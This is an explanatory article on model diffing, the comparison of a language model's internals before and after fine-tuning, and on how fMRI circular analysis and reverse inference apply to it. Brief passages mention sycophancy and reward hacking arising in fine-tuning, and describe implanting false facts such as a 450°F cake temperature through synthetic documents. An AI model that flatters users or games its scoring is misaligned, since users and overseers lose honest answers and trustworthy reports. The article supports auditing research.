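# Circular analysis and reverse inference in studies of what fine-tuning changed

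## How researchers look for what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into a chat assistant, to improve it at a specialism such as mathematics, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. In model diffing, researchers compare a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to find what the training changed. This is difficult because a difference between the two sets of measurements can come from the text the researcher ran the models on, or from the measuring method, rather than from the training. Neuroscientists who scan human brains ran into closely related problems in the 2000s.

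### Weights, activations and a model that bakes at 450°F

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using a stack of layers, 26 of them in Google's small Gemma 3 1B. At each token position, every layer computes a vector, which in this model is a list of 1,152 numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors are the model's activations, and they depend on the text. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its output from its input, and they are the same for every text.

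Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines the form in which training continues on the new data, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) often ten to a thousand times lower than before. Another form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights as they are and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. In both forms, the altered weights change the model's activations on the same text, which changes its output.

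A convenient example is a model from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) that was fine-tuned on the false fact that cakes typically bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers implanted a range of false facts in language models. For each fact, they gave a language model a detailed description of a world in which it is true and had the model generate documents set in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. They then fine-tuned a chat model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages and put a tag at the head of each synthetic document because the model otherwise tended to bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. The fine-tuned models generally applied the false facts in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven, though less reliably where a fact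 was blatantly absurd.

### Why anyone compares the two models

Here the researchers knew what they had put into the model, but usually nobody has such a list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Behavioural tests catch the problems that somebody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the task to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading the other million. An auditor who trusts the old model would similarly like to check just what changed in the new one. The auditor may also be an outsider. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning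 Prior*, consider an operator or regulator who must check what a model has learned without seeing its training data. Some of the interest is also curiosity about what happens inside a text predictor when training turns it into an assistant.

### The tools

The most direct comparison subtracts the model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. This shows how large the update was and where it occurred, but little about what it means, because the weights aren't labelled with what they do. The size can still matter for interpretation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that a final training stage had no behavioural effect in a 70-billion-parameter model, then found that the stage had changed that model's weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. The missing effect is therefore weak evidence about that kind of training.

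To compute an activation difference, a researcher runs both models on the same text and subtracts the starting model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and position. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web texts and averaged the differences at each position. The texts were not chosen for any connection to cakes or the other subjects of the fine-tunes under study.

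A probe is a simple, usually linear classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether implanted claims resemble true statements inside the model. Plausible claims often did, but the probes could still distinguish claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world from true statements. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

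A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is one latent, and on any given text nearly all the strengths c are zero. A person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is strongest and labels the latent, for example as "baking instructions". In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) applied dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 latents to Gemma 3 1B. After fine-tuning on a logic task, activations at a late layer pointed in almost the same direction as before (cosine similarity 0.96, where 1 means identical direction), but the latent strengths had a similarity of only 0.56 in the largest dictionary. The dictionary itself may cause part of that gap, because a latent's strength is exactly zero below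 a threshold and a slight shift in the activations can switch the latent on or off.

Crosscoders are dictionaries that researchers train on two models at once. Each latent has one strength on a given text but a separate direction for rebuilding each model's activation. If the direction has almost no length for the starting model but a substantial length for the fine-tuned model, training appears to have added the latent. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. By this measure, between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model. Most had no evident meaning, and later work showed that a latent can look new when it is not.

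Two methods turn a vector into words. A model's last step converts its final activation into token scores, and the logit lens applies that step to a vector from the middle of the network. Patchscope inserts the vector into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats a pattern (a token, an arrow, the same token again), so that the model next predicts a token close to the vector's content. When Minder and colleagues applied Patchscope to the average activation difference of a Gemma 3 1B cake model, the top token was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52.

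Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text. Minder and colleagues asked the cake model for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When they added the activation difference, the model produced a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Steering is stronger evidence than a label because it shows that the direction influences behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that it is still not an explanation, because one intervention can disturb several things at once.

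The cake model is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual property so that researchers can check a method's answer. Minder and colleagues used 33 of them. They gave the Patchscope, logit lens and steering results to a language-model agent, which had to work out the purpose of each fine-tune. It identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. For the Gemma cake model, it described the purpose as "technical culinary instruction", which earned a grade of 3 out of 5. Minder and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for broad ones like chat training.

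### What "changed" means

Any claim that fine-tuning changed a property of a model is a comparison with what that property would have been without the training, so the fine-tuned model alone cannot support it. For example, a latent for oven temperatures in the cake model may have been just as active before the model was trained on cakes. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) make this point about explanation methods in general in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*.

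If the researcher has kept a copy of the starting model, "without that training" is available for inspection, and a before-and-after comparison answers the question in its broadest form. Most claims are narrower. Somebody who writes that the *false cake facts* changed X means that the same amount of training on similar documents, without those facts, would have left X different. Call the model from that second run the control. Then

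X(cake) − X(start) = [X(cake) − X(control)] + [X(control) − X(start)].

The first bracket is the effect of the false facts, and the second is the effect any fine-tuning of this kind would have had. Comparing the cake model with its starting model gives only the sum of the two, so that comparison alone can't show how much each contributed.

Estimating the first bracket requires a second training run. Barez and colleagues describe the general design, the forked run, in which several continuations start from one saved model and differ in a single factor. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used this design to fine-tune pairs of models on the same problems, with the same target answers and the same number of updates. The prompts for one model in each pair requested the answer format in ordinary words, while the prompts for the other used an arbitrary code. Both models learned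 the formats equally well, but in all six pairs, the late layers' contribution depended more on the model's own fine-tuned early layers in the model trained with codes. Because the models in a pair differed by design only in the form of the request, Zhou could attribute the effect to it.

### Adjusting old mechanisms or building new ones

Before 2025, the prevailing finding was that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model has already learned. Jain and colleagues studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had compiled a program into the weights or trained the network on an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning on a new task, the old ability usually survived beneath a small amount of new computation, which they called a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often brought the ability back.

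Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found something similar in a full-sized model, Llama-7B. The task was to keep track of which object is in which box. A circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another, matched the whole model's accuracy of 66 percent. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82 percent. In those versions, the same 72 heads alone reached 72 and 73 percent, compared with about 1 percent for random sets of heads. But this test starts from the original model's circuit, so it favours whatever the models share. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one.

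Later findings are less uniform. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had used tasks on which the starting model already did well. They chose mathematical problems on which it did badly, and found that the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, fitted a sparse dictionary to the change in computation between a mathematics model and a version trained to reason at length. Judging by the texts that activate them, only 8.6 percent of the sampled latents related to reasoning, and nearly half looked like latents from any language model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports many new latents after training on example answers and few after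 training on a reward score, but it relies on the crosscoder length measure.

The results from Gupta and colleagues come closest to the older view, and they also show why the counterfactual matters. Chat models often drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and a common explanation is the data used in chat training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a suggested answer. In chat format, the resulting model dropped correct answers under suggestion at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples, although it also answered fewer questions correctly when no answer was suggested. The attention heads responsible were there before either fine-tune. Whether fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms or builds new ones seems to depend on how well the starting model already did the task and on what the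 researcher counts as a change.

### The same problem in the brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres to a side, and repeatedly records a value for each one. A single voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. An experimenter who wants to know where the brain responds to faces cannot say in advance which voxels will do so, and therefore runs the same statistical test on all of them. With 50,000 voxels and a threshold that lets through one chance result in twenty, about 2,500 would pass even if no part of the brain responded to faces. A researcher with a million crosscoder latents faces much the same problem. Standard statistical corrections account for the number of tests, but they do not by themselves prevent two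 further errors.

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data both to choose which voxels or latents to examine and to measure the effect there. Reverse inference means concluding that a process is at work because a region or latent associated with it is active.

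## Circular analysis in brain imaging

Using the same scan to choose voxels and to measure an effect in them is sometimes harmless. According to *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), the analysis is circular if the selection criterion and the result statistic are not independent under the null hypothesis. The selection criterion is the rule for which voxels to keep, such as "responds more to faces than to houses", and the result statistic is the number the researcher then reports for those voxels. The null hypothesis is that the effect does not exist, so the analysis is circular if passing the selection would make a voxel more likely to show an effect even when there is none.

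Choosing voxels by anatomy, such as everything inside the amygdala, avoids circularity because a voxel's position doesn't depend on the noise in its measurements. Choosing voxels that respond more to faces than to houses, and then using the same data to report how much more they respond to faces, is circular. It is harder to judge an analysis that selects voxels with a high total response to faces and houses, then tests for a difference between the two. If there are equal numbers of face and house trials, the effects of noise on the total and the difference cancel out. If there are more face trials, the average response to houses is noisier, so the selection tends to pick voxels where noise raised that response. This makes the response to faces look too small by comparison.

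### Why selected effects come out too large

Let θ be the true effect in some voxel, and let the scan return an estimate x = θ + ε, where the noise ε averages zero over many repeated scans. The researcher keeps the voxel only if x exceeds a threshold t. The average estimate, over the occasions when the researcher keeps the voxel, is

E[x | x > t] = θ + E[ε | ε > t − θ].

The last term is the average noise in the cases where the noise was high enough to put the voxel over the threshold. Noise that averages zero overall must average more than zero once the low values are removed, so this term is positive whatever the true effect. A second scan has new noise that did not affect the selection, so its estimate of the effect averages θ.

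The size of the bias depends on how far the true effect is from the threshold. The table assumes a threshold of 3 and normally distributed (bell-shaped) noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average estimate when it passes | Average on a second scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.37 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.80 | 3 |
| 5 | 97.7% | 5.06 | 5 |

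Strong effects pass the threshold almost every time, so selection hardly distorts them. Weak effects pass only when noise inflates the measurement, and those that pass look much like noise alone. After selection, a true effect of 1 averages 3.37, while no effect averages 3.28. A stricter threshold increases the distortion. If the researcher raises it to 4, a true effect of 1 passes less often and averages 4.28 when it does.

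### A real region with a false effect

Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the bias in a simulated brain scan of 18,000 voxels with four experimental conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels at the centre responded equally to A and B and not at all to C or D. They searched for voxels that responded more to A than to D, using a threshold corrected for the number of tests, and found the block. They then averaged the selected voxels and tested whether the region responded more to A than to B. Because the simulated block responded equally to both, a valid test at the 5 percent level should have come out positive in about 5 runs out of 100, but theirs came out positive in 20.

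The error arose at the edges of the block. Noise had raised the response to A in some voxels there, so they were selected, and lowered it in others, so they were missed. The same noise then made A look stronger than B. The distortion disappeared when the researchers chose the voxels with separate data.

Their other demonstration began with a real experiment. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether the pattern of activity in inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, contained information about the type of object and about the judgement. They used a classifier, a procedure that predicts the condition from the pattern across voxels. It is well known that a classifier should not be tested on the data that trained it. With 100 voxels and 100 data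 points, a linear classifier can perfectly separate any two groups, even groups of random numbers. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on even-numbered ones.

Before training the classifier, the researchers had used all the runs to select voxels in the area that differed between at least two conditions. The classifier identified both the object type and the judgement with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers and repeated the procedure, they got equivalent results. The selection had kept voxels whose noise happened to agree between odd and even runs, so the test runs were no longer independent of the training runs.

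Selecting voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object type fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. The circular analysis had made the spurious finding about the judgement look as good as the real but inflated finding about object type.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked for circular analysis in all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42 percent), at least one analysis of selected data was not independent of the selection. Another 20 described their methods too briefly to tell. The 57 papers did not necessarily reach wrong conclusions. The main claim in some may not have rested on the circular analysis, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues could not measure how large the distortions were.

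### Correlations that were too high

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came to the same problem through suspiciously high published correlations between people's brain activity and their scores on psychological questionnaires. In one experiment with 13 people, reported distress at being left out of a game correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. Another team reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a visual area to angry speech.

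Measurement error should make such figures rare. The reliability of a measure is how well it agrees with itself when researchers repeat it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unreliable measure can't correlate strongly with anything, since much of its variation is noise. The standard formula is

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

Vul and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that the reliability of personality scales is at most about 0.8 and that of fMRI measures is about 0.7. With those reliabilities, the expected correlation would be about 0.74 even if brain activity and personality corresponded perfectly. They later accepted that "upper bound" was too strong a term for this figure, because it limits the average result and a single small sample can exceed it by luck. The reliability estimates were also rough, and one study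 of a memory task found values from 0.23 to 0.93. A reported correlation above 0.74 is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show what went wrong.

Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations of this kind and emailed the researchers about their methods. They received replies for 53 articles, 28 of which had used a circular procedure. In those 28, the researchers computed a separate correlation across people for every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the average or the highest correlation among them, all from the same data. In Vul and colleagues' final count, 78 of the published correlations exceeded 0.74, and 66 of those came from circular analyses.

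They also tried the procedure on pure noise, simulating experiments with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and a made-up personality score. The selected voxels correlated with the score at around 0.8, and the scatterplots looked convincing. In a similar exercise outside brain imaging, they compared ten days of temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange. The instruments they selected had an average correlation of −0.87 with the temperature, but this would not help anyone predict their prices.

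The error is especially easy to miss in a comparison between two groups. One study in the survey reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the reverse pattern. The researchers had chosen the insula location because the correlation there was highest in men, and the other location because it was highest in women. Because this selection inflated only one group's correlation at each location, random numbers could have produced the same apparently strong evidence of a sex difference.

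Comparisons of the same cells before and after a treatment can also be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a 2019 guide for authors and reviewers, gives the example of a population of neurons whose average activity does not change. Researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the busy ones less active. This will happen even if the treatment does nothing. Some neurons were in the quiet group only because noise lowered their first measurement, and that noise is not expected to recur in the second.

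### What a corrected threshold guarantees

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the criticised studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that a whole-brain search is a single step in which the researcher tests every voxel, applies a threshold that allows for the number of tests, and reports where the correlation is reliably different from zero. On their account, the correlation printed beside each region only describes a result that the search has already established. They also argued that with typical sample sizes, noise alone would rarely produce correlations as large as the published ones, and estimated the bias at about 0.12.

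They are right about detection, because a threshold that keeps the chance of any false detection at 5 percent does so regardless of what the researcher later writes about the size of the effect. In their *Reply to comments* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search is a sound way to find regions where a correlation exists. Both sides also agreed that the reported correlations were too high, but they disagreed about how much and whether it mattered.

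Vul and colleagues had the better case on whether the inflated correlations mattered, because researchers had plainly been interpreting the sizes of correlations. A 2005 paper by Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute reported that a brain measure explained 74 percent of the differences between people in how accurately they sensed their own bodies, against 16 percent for a questionnaire. The larger figure came from a circular analysis and the smaller one from an ordinary correlation, so the comparison was unfair to the questionnaire. Size also affects what a correlation can mean. A correlation of 0.1 between anxiety and a brain response might only show that anxious people drink more coffee, which affects blood flow.

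There is little evidence on how much circular analysis inflates correlations. Lieberman and colleagues got their estimate of 0.12 by comparing the average circular and non-circular correlations in Vul and colleagues' survey. But published non-circular correlations are probably inflated as well, since researchers tend to publish the significant ones. Reanalysing a study's data with independent selection is a more direct test, but Vul and colleagues knew of only one such attempt when they wrote their reply. In that reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, a correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, which reduces the share of variation explained from 66 to 31 percent. As for noise, the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 had 12 participants on average, fewer than the 18 that Lieberman and colleagues had taken as typical.

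Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, thought that the correlations were inflated mainly because the samples were small, rather than because of circularity. Suppose a researcher avoids circularity by picking ten brain regions in advance by anatomy, then tests 20 people, and the true correlation in every region is 0.4. After correction for ten tests, each region has only a 13 percent chance of a significant result, and no observed correlation below 0.6 can be significant in a sample that small. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged 0.69.

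The formula above also covers this case. A small sample makes the noise large compared with the effect, and the significance test acts as the threshold. The researcher introduces the selection by writing up only the significant regions. If the researcher reported all ten correlations, their average would be about right. A whole-brain search makes the same kind of selection on a much larger scale, automatically discarding tens of thousands of results. Circularity and small samples can therefore both contribute to an inflated correlation, and a study with both problems is worse off than a study with only one.

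Yarkoni also pointed out that a weak relationship extending over half the brain will pass a strict threshold in only a few places, where it will look very strong. Readers may then wrongly conclude that a trait depends on one or two specialised regions.

### The dead salmon

The best-known cautionary example in brain imaging concerns a different error. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. Using a threshold that one voxel in a thousand would pass by chance, and requiring at least three active voxels to be adjacent, they found 16 significant voxels out of 8,064. Several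 of these formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass the one-in-a-thousand threshold by chance. Researchers usually smooth their images by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, so these false positives tend to occur in groups, and requiring a small cluster gives little protection. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at a much more lenient threshold than usual. All the major software packages offered these corrections, but researchers often left them out. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues report that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them, as had 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session.

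The salmon result came from a failure to correct for multiple tests. The analysis was not circular, because nobody went on to measure the size of the salmon's response in the 16 voxels. Bennett and colleagues draw this distinction. Without a correction, a search returns too many voxels where there is no effect, whereas in a circular analysis the researcher overstates the effect in whichever voxels the search returned.

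Either error can occur without the other. In Kriegeskorte and colleagues' simulation, the search was properly corrected, but the comparison of A with B was still wrong. If a researcher instead picks a region with a lenient, uncorrected threshold and then tests it once on new data, the region will contain some useless voxels, but the test is valid. The worst combination is an uncorrected search followed by a measurement on the same data, because the measurement will look impressive and seem to confirm a region that may have come from noise.

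### The remedies and their costs

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend first asking whether selection is necessary. A researcher can map the whole brain, correct for the number of tests and report the results for every location. If the question requires a closer look at some voxels, the researcher should show that the selection is independent of the result, and can then use all the data for both selection and analysis. A researcher who can't show this needs separate data for each.

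One source of separate data is a localiser, a scan used only to find the region. To study how a face-sensitive area responds to emotion, for example, an experimenter first shows faces and houses to find the area in each person, then runs the actual experiment. The localiser takes extra scanner time and restricts the study to the voxels it picks out. Vul and colleagues note that the voxels most active in a task may not be the ones whose activity best tracks differences between people. Choosing regions by anatomy needs no extra scan, but the same function can sit in slightly different places in different brains.

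With split halves, the researcher uses half of the scanner runs to select voxels and the other half to measure the effect. The selection can then follow any rule, including one based on the effect under study. Each measurement uses only half the data, so its noise is about 1.4 times as large (the square root of two). This is less serious than it sounds for correlations across people, because every person still contributes a data point and the final result needs only one test rather than thousands. The analysis becomes circular again if a researcher who dislikes the result changes the selection rule and repeats the measurement on the same second half.

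Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher sets aside a small part, selects voxels with the rest, measures the effect in the part set aside, and repeats this until every part has been set aside once. The researcher must redo the selection from scratch in each round, which takes more computation. Selecting once on all the data and cross-validating afterwards repeats the mistake from the object-recognition experiment. The selected voxels may also differ between rounds, so the final number may not describe any single region.

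How the researcher divides the data determines what the result applies to. If the two halves are different runs with the same people, a good result shows that the effect would reappear in those people, but it may not hold for others. Vul and colleagues originally recommended dividing by runs, but accepted in their reply that claims about people in general might require dividing by people.

Correcting for multiple tests solves the problem in the salmon study. Controlling the family-wise error rate at 5 percent keeps the chance of any false detection in the brain to at most 5 percent. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50,000 voxels, each voxel would need a result that chance produces only once in a million tests. This threshold is stricter than necessary because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal and are not fully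 separate tests. As a result, researchers miss real effects. Other methods estimate how similar neighbouring voxels are and set a less strict threshold.

Controlling the false discovery rate at 5 percent is more lenient because it allows some false detections, as long as they average no more than about 5 percent of all detections. The researcher finds more real effects, but some voxels on the map are probably wrong, and the researcher can't tell which.

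Neither correction makes the estimated sizes accurate. Both usually raise the threshold, and a weak effect passes a higher threshold only if noise inflates its estimate more. To report both where an effect is and how large it is, a researcher needs to correct for the search and measure the effect in independent data.

### What later audits found

A correction only works if its assumptions hold. Many fMRI researchers test clusters instead of single voxels. They first mark every voxel above a preliminary threshold, then check whether any group of adjoining marked voxels is larger than chance would produce. This detects weak, widespread effects more easily, but the researcher has to know how large chance clusters get. Vul and colleagues had already found several studies that got this wrong by using a preliminary threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels, citing an older paper for the claim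 that false detections would be extremely rare. Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with the scan settings from one of these studies, and nearly every run contained a cluster that passed. The minimum for that study should have been 41 voxels.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested three common software packages on scans of people who were resting with no task. They analysed the scans as though the people had been following a task schedule, so any "response" to the schedule was a false detection. They ran 3 million random group analyses with the software set to a 5 percent error rate. The share of analyses with a false detection stayed below 5 percent for tests of single voxels but exceeded it for tests of clusters.

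News of the paper led many people to think that brain imaging as a whole had been discredited. Eklund and colleagues then asked the journal to correct two sentences that could be read as overstating the result. In the corrected wording, the findings call into question "a number of fMRI studies" and mainly affect weakly significant results. A rebuttal, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, accepted that the cluster test fails, but only when researchers set the preliminary threshold too low. That fault is narrower than the headlines suggested, but it is common. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (2018) covered 388 studies. Of the 270 that tested clusters, 121 used a preliminary threshold more lenient than the recommended 0.001, and another 21 did not report theirs.

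Correction across voxels also doesn't account for the number of different analyses a researcher runs. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (2020), a review of 86 imaging studies of people who had lost language abilities after a stroke, found that the studies reported between 1 and 64 analyses each and that none had corrected for this number. Circular analysis also persisted, and was the most common serious fault in the review's miscellaneous category. Two studies had defined a region and compared conditions in it using the same data. Eight others had defined a region using one group of people, such as healthy volunteers, and then compared that group with another in the same region.

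## Circular selection when two models are compared

A comparison of two language models can offer as many places to look as a brain scan, and researchers usually start by searching them all. Suppose a researcher has a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents and wants to know how fine-tuning on false facts about cake changed a chat model. The researcher runs the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same 400 prompts, computes how much each latent's average activation changed, ranks the latents by that change and keeps the top ten.

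This search becomes circular if the researcher then uses the same 400 prompts to describe the ten latents. The reported size of the change will be too large, as it was for the selected voxels. If a classifier uses the ten latents to tell which model produced an activation, its accuracy on these prompts will also be too high, just as the brain-imaging classifier succeeded on random numbers. And if the researcher names each latent after the prompts on which it changed most, the label will partly describe the prompts that got the latent selected by chance.

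### A search with nothing to find

Suppose that fine-tuning caused no true change in any latent, meaning that each latent's shifts average zero over all the prompts the researcher could have used. Fine-tuning still shifts nearly every activation a little, making a given latent slightly stronger on some prompts and slightly weaker on others, so the shifts won't average exactly zero over any particular 400 prompts. If they have a standard deviation of 1 unit from prompt to prompt, the average over 400 prompts has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05 units, which is how far it typically falls from the true average.

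If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 16,384 such averages will be about 4 standard errors above zero, or 0.2 units. A latent picked in advance would show a change that large by chance only about once in 30,000 tries, so the result looks decisive. But the same latent's expected change on 400 fresh prompts is zero.

Now suppose that fine-tuning really strengthened 200 of the latents, all by the same amount. The table shows average results for the ten top-ranked latents, with all changes measured in standard errors.

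| True change in 200 latents | How many of the top ten truly changed | Average change on the selection prompts | Average change on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

As with voxels, a weak change looks almost the same as no change on the selection prompts. With a true change of 2 standard errors, the search works well, since eight of the ten latents really did change, but the reported size is still more than twice what fresh prompts would give. Using more prompts helps because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Using 1,600 prompts instead of 400 would turn a true change of 1 standard error into 2.

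Real latents violate these assumptions in two ways, which have opposite effects. Many are active on the same prompts, which makes the search effectively smaller and the largest chance result less extreme. But a latent active on only three of the 400 prompts has an average based on three numbers, and such averages are extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts. To find how large the top chance result would be in a particular dataset, a researcher can randomly swap which model counts as "before" on each prompt and then repeat the ranking.

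Testing a result on data that weren't used to select it is much cheaper here than in brain imaging, because 400 more prompts cost very little compared with a second scan. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) builds this separation into a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task. Participants find the parts on training prompts, tune their settings on validation prompts, and receive a final score on a private test set. They never see the private set, so they can't keep adjusting a method to suit it. For one task, the private set also contains names and objects that are absent from the public prompts. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews the statistical alternative, which is to correct a result for the way the researcher selected it. This correction is most useful where new data are hard to get, which is seldom true of prompts.

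### Prompts, training runs and dictionaries

In a model comparison, chance comes from which prompts the researcher used and which training run produced the fine-tuned model. There is no real equivalent of scanner noise, because running the same model twice on a prompt gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuit discovery, the search for the connections between components that a model uses for a task, depends on the prompts. For each prompt, they replaced the signal on a connection with its value from an altered prompt and recorded the effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the connection's average effect. They then built 100 new datasets by randomly drawing prompts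 with replacement from the original dataset, and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between two of the resulting circuits was 0.56, meaning that on average 56 percent of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

Circuits found in a single model overlap by about 56 percent when the prompts are resampled. The same overlap between a circuit found in a fine-tuned model and one that somebody else published for the starting model would therefore be no evidence of change. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

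New prompts are also a weak test if they closely resemble the old ones. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, using sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. A researcher who selects connections with one template and confirms them on new sentences from the same template has therefore confirmed them only for that template. Paraphrasing changed circuits less in the study by Méloux and colleagues, where the overlap averaged 0.80, but they did not paraphrase the agreement task.

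Testing more prompts does not guard against chance in the training run. Fine-tuning the same model again on the same data gives different weights if the examples are in a different order, so a change may hold on every prompt and still be specific to one run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish between an artefact, meaning one trained model, and the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times with different random starting weights and data orders, so that researchers could check which findings hold for the procedure.

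For a change averaged over n prompts and R fine-tuning runs, the standard error is roughly

√(s²ᵣᵤₙ / R + s²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ / n),

where the two values of s are the standard deviations across runs and across prompts. In the earlier example, the standard deviation across prompts was 1 and n was 400. Suppose that a latent's true change also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error for one run is then 0.11 instead of 0.05. A hundred times as many prompts would reduce it only to 0.10, whereas three more runs would reduce it to 0.07. A researcher with a single run can't even estimate how much the runs vary.

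Sellam and colleagues estimate the combined uncertainty by resampling both the runs and the test examples. Their method also covers paired designs, in which each starting model has its own modified version, as in a fine-tuning study. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) likewise uses run-to-run noise as the standard for judging what post-training changed. But repeating runs takes a lot of compute. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of where language models' cognitive biases come from, reports fine-tuning with three random seeds and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare. Three runs are better than one, but the 95 percent confidence interval for their average still extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side, compared with 0.7 for ten runs.

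How much repetition a study needs depends on its claim. An auditor examining what is inside one model before its release needs fresh prompts but no further training runs. Someone who claims that training on false cake facts generally produces a certain change needs both fresh prompts and further training runs.

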